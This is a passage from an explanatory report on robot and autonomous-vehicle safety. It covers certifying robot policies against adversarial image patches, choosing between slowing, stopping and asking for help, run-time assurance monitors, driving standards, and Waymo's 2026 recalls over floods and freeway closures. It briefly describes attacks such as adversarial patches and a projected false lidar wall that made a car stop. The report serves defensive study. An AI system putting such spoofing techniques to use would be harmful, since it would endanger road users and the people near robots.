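With 64 masks, one of the set sizes tested, the check runs the policy at least 65 times per decision and could run it more than 4,000 times. A conformal threshold determines how close the movements have to be, and the main experiments set its target $\alpha$ at 0.5. This makes the definition of "close" stricter but allows up to half of the unattacked runs to go without a certificate.

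| Policy and setting | Succeeded under attack with the defence | Succeeded with every movement certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 94% | 94% |
| π0.5, simulated | 91% | 77% |
| π0, simulated | 84% | 62% |
| π0.5, real arm | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Without the defence, the real arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with no patch and 4 of 10 with one. With the defence, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a patch, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

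The certificate guarantees only that the movement is close to one the policy would have made with the patch hidden. The movement may still be wrong, because the policy may fail even without an attack or may need something that the masks cover. The certificate doesn't apply to laser glare across the whole image or to a patch larger than the assumed size.

Masking the image also fails to detect a policy that relies on a stale expectation. If a policy always reaches for the place where the bottle stood during training, masking hardly changes its movement, so the movement passes every check. To detect that kind of conflict, a monitor has to compare the place the arm is reaching for with a separate measurement of the object's position.

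## What should a robot do once it has found a conflict?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot may have only a second or two to respond, and it usually doesn't know the cause. It therefore needs a response that is acceptable under several possible explanations. The options range from giving one reading less weight to stopping completely.

### From a wider error margin to a full stop

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
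|---|---|---|
| Widen the uncertainty | One odd reading, with nothing close by | A lasting error still pulls the estimate |
| Look again from elsewhere | The robot has time and can move safely | Both views may share a blind spot |
| Exclude a source | Other evidence shows which source is wrong | The robot may drop the good one |
| Slow down | There may be a hazard, but the cause is unclear | Some hazards are dangerous at any speed |
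| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | The answer may come too late |
| Switch to a safe fallback | The main controller is no longer trustworthy | The fallback may rely on the same wrong map |
| Stop | A hazard is likely, or nothing else is safe | The robot may stop in a dangerous place |

A robot can combine these, for example by slowing down while it takes a second look.

Widening the position uncertainty only matters if the planner uses it. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide leaves a gap on each side equal to 10 cm plus three standard deviations of its position error. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, it needs an opening of 1.1 m. If a conflict doubles the standard deviation to 10 cm, it needs 1.4 m and will no longer try a 1.2 m doorway.

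Excluding a source can also force a robot to abandon its task. In the corridor with four landmarks, dropping one suspect landmark raises the protection level against an error in another from 0.81 m to 1.03 m. The robot then has to give up a task with an alert limit of 1 m, even though its position estimate has probably improved. For a remembered object, the equivalent of exclusion is to stop trusting the memory without deleting it, as the system on the robot dog Spot did.

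A robot has to ask for help early. A remote operator might need ten seconds to understand a scene, and a car at 65 mph covers about 290 m in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before it asks. The operator needs the raw camera image as well as the robot's interpretation of it, because a wrong interpretation could mislead both of them. The low abstention scores in Yeke and colleagues' tests suggest that robots that plan with language models may not ask for help unless an engineer prompts them to.

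### Weighing the costs

Which response is best depends on how likely a real obstacle is and on what each mistake costs. The following costs are made up for illustration. On a fast road, a collision costs 500, stopping costs 20 (mainly because another car may hit the stopped one from behind), and slowing down costs 2. Slowing removes 95% of the expected collision cost, and stopping removes all of it. If $p$ is the probability of a real obstacle, the expected costs are

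$$\text{drive on: } 500p \qquad \text{slow down: } 2 + 25p \qquad \text{stop: } 20$$

Slowing is better than driving on when $2 + 25p$ is less than $500p$, which is true when $p$ exceeds 2/475, or about 0.4%. Stopping is better than slowing when $p$ exceeds 18/25, or 72%.

| Chance of a real obstacle | Drive on | Slow down | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 | Drive on |
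| 1% | 5 | 2.3 | 20 | Slow down |
| 10% | 50 | 4.5 | 20 | Slow down |
| 50% | 250 | 14.5 | 20 | Slow down |
| 90% | 450 | 24.5 | 20 | Stop |

Slowing is best over such a wide range of probabilities that the car doesn't need an accurate estimate. If it estimates 50% when the right figure is 5%, it still correctly slows down. A car that could only drive on or stop would switch to stopping at 4%. At 3% it would drive on, with an expected loss of 15, although slowing would have an expected loss of less than 3.

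The result depends on how much slowing helps. Slowing usually helps a lot with an obstacle ahead, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s but 19 m from 15 m/s. If slowing removed only half of the harm from a collision, it would be the best choice for probabilities between 0.8% and 7.2%. If it removed 10% or less, it would never be better than both alternatives. Slowing helps this little with deep water across the road, because a car that drives in slowly may still float away.

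In an empty corridor, the penalty for stopping might be only 1. Stopping is then always better than slowing, and better than driving on whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 0.2%. In the earlier office doorway cases, the probabilities of a closed door and of mislocalisation added up to about 96% where the door was often closed and about 69% where it was rarely closed. A mislocalised robot that detects an obstruction is probably facing a real wall, so something solid is likely to be ahead in both cases. The robot should therefore stop in both, and the cause affects only what it does next.

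The same costs can be used to decide whether to take a second look. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstacle on the fast road, and a second look is right 90% of the time. If it confirms the obstacle, the probability rises to 90% and the car should stop, at a cost of 20. If not, the probability falls to 10% and the car should slow down, at a cost of 4.5. The average is 12.25, compared with 14.5 for slowing down without looking again, so the second look is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.25. A second look that is bound to repeat the first result, as happened at most of Spot's viewpoints, has no value.

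### When stopping is dangerous

Whether stopping is safe depends on the robot and where it is. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. ActFovea, for example, halts a simulated arm when the camera image freezes. Stopping is usually safe for a slow cart in a warehouse, but a car that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle, and one that stops on a level crossing or in rising water may be in more danger than if it had kept moving.

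Some machines can't stop safely by switching off. A drone without power falls, and so does a two-legged robot in mid-stride. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways to stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which an arm may need to keep holding a heavy part above someone's hands.

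An attacker may want the robot to stop, and could use a false obstruction to steal from a delivery robot, block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. Sato and colleagues projected a false lidar wall that made a self-driving vehicle stop and stay there. In the example, the penalty for stopping when the obstacle is false is 20, while the penalty for slowing is only 2. An attacker therefore has less to gain from a car that slows on weak evidence and stops only on strong evidence. The attacker can respond by making the false evidence stronger, for instance by deceiving two sensors at once.

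A robot that ignored an obstruction after a fixed time would get past a wall that isn't there, but it would also drive into a real one. It is safer to require positive evidence that the way is clear, preferably from a different kind of sensor. Meanwhile, the robot can move to a place where waiting does less harm, such as the side of the corridor, using only space that its sensors show to be free.

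### A simple controller that can take over

Even a well-chosen response fails if the program that carries it out is malfunctioning. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), addresses this by running two controllers: a complex one that does the job well but that nobody can prove safe, and a simple one that may only brake or hold a position but that engineers can check thoroughly. A third program, the decision module, lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still keep the robot safe. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how to apply it to aircraft.

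The decision module needs to know the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. At each check it works out $\text{Reach}(x, \Delta)$, all the states the robot could get into from its present state $x$ during the next interval $\Delta$, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller stays in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

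The module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe, so it isn't enough for the robot to be safe now.

For a robot in a corridor whose simple controller only brakes, the condition reduces to a stopping distance. If its top speed is $v$, its braking deceleration is $a$, and $T$ is the time until the next check plus the delay in the brakes, it needs

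$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a total delay of 0.3 s, the robot needs about 1.6 m to stop. If the distance sensor may be off by 30 cm, the module has to switch when the sensor reads less than 1.9 m. The learned policy may still plan a bad route, but it can't drive the robot into a stationary object that the sensor detects correctly.

The guarantee therefore depends on where the distance comes from. If the module took it from the floor plan, which shows an open corridor, it would never brake for a parked trolley. A sensible rule is to use the shorter of the mapped and measured distances, so that the map can only make the robot more cautious. However, the robot may then brake for a mapped wall that somebody has taken down.

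The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter shows how useful a map can be for triggering an emergency maneuver. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain heights, and if a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Terrain rarely changes, so the stored heights are reliable, but the system wouldn't react to a new radio mast that isn't in the data.

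Run-time assurance has two further limits. The complex and simple controllers may depend on the same perception software, which would expose both to a common-cause failure like that of the two frozen sensors on flight 888T. Also, for some tasks no simple action is safe. A cart in a corridor can brake, but a robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil has to find a safe place to put it down, which may require the same scene understanding that has just failed.

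### What standards and rules require of a fallback

For road vehicles, the basic term is the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the system may ask a human driver to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It may stop in the lane or drive to the shoulder first. J3016 doesn't specify which is right in a given case, because it defines terms and doesn't set performance requirements.

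UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways with a driver on board, lists road construction among the unplanned events that require the system to hand over to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds, so the handover helps only if the car recognises the roadworks well in advance. The regulation separately requires emergency braking when a collision is imminent.

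California's latest regulations let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that automated vehicles may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Any automated vehicle already inside must leave, so a car whose only fallback is to stop where it is can't comply. The regulations also set new standards for remote operations staff.

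According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, autonomous vehicle companies in California must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can have a fleet directed out of an area within two minutes. Such an order works like a rapid map update. It can keep later cars out of the area, but it is too slow to help the first car that arrives, which still has to detect the hazard and respond by itself. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 900 m in 30 seconds and about 3.5 km in two minutes.

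### Water that the car had detected

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May because cars on higher-speed roads might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

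Claims Journal (2026) reported that a creek swept away an unoccupied Waymo car that had entered a flooded lane in San Antonio in late April. The filing doesn't state the software's estimate of the water's depth or how it set the car's speed. The car had already detected the water, so it needed a rule that made it stop or turn back while it still could. A more sensitive water detector wouldn't have been enough.

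As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and changed its cars' maps to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted in its acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

A map restriction only works if somebody applies it before the car arrives. Claims Journal reported that in May another Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts to plan its response to floods, so the prior information was late and the car had to rely on its perception and decision-making.

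### Closed lanes on the freeway

The freeway cases involved failures of both recognition and response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way.

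The resulting recall covered 3,871 driving systems. Waymo described the defect as failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition of cones wouldn't correct the priorities. For example, suppose a car recognises every cone and, at full speed, has a 2% chance of hitting a slow truck in its own lane. With the values used above, the expected penalty is 10 for driving on and 2.5 for slowing. If the software treats the closed lane as nearly empty and assigns a penalty of 1 to entering it, the car will steer between the cones. If the real chance of hitting a worker or a machine there is 5%, the penalty should be 25. Waymo hasn't published the values its software uses.

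Waymo doesn't blame a prior map in any of these filings, and it left the cause field blank in both the flooding report and the construction report. The construction report doesn't describe what the cars' maps showed, though a map that showed the Phoenix ramps as open would have been out of date on those nights. The report describes the closures as planned, so someone knew about them before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned closures better, which suggests that it considered advance information part of the solution.

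The software update improved recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in such a zone, which fits the example in which slowing is worthwhile even at a low probability. Other changes improved the response to emergency vehicles and allowed more remote assistance for cars that had entered a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Its cars were due back on Bay Area freeways around the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

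Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

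On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

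Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its US markets but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

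On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that by 30 November Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

These incidents don't show whether the June update helped. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars met and how many they handled correctly, and Waymo's filings don't include those numbers. The update may have prevented many incursions, but it didn't prevent enough to satisfy the regulator.

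### When may the robot start again?

A robot that stops correctly can still cause harm by moving again too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo issued a software update for this, but the problem persisted. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

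Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal doesn't explain why the car then stopped obeying. The software may have treated the officer as gone once it could no longer detect them. Canh and colleagues' visibility check prevents the same error with remembered objects. Waymo completed a software fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

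A robot should therefore restart only when it has evidence that the hazard has gone, such as a clear view of the empty junction. It can get stuck waiting if it misses that evidence, for instance if the officer drove away while a truck blocked the view. With the earlier costs, moving off has an expected cost of $500p$, where $p$ is the chance that the hazard is still there. If waiting for a remote operator costs 1, the robot should move off unaided only when $p$ is below 0.2%, and otherwise it should ask the operator.
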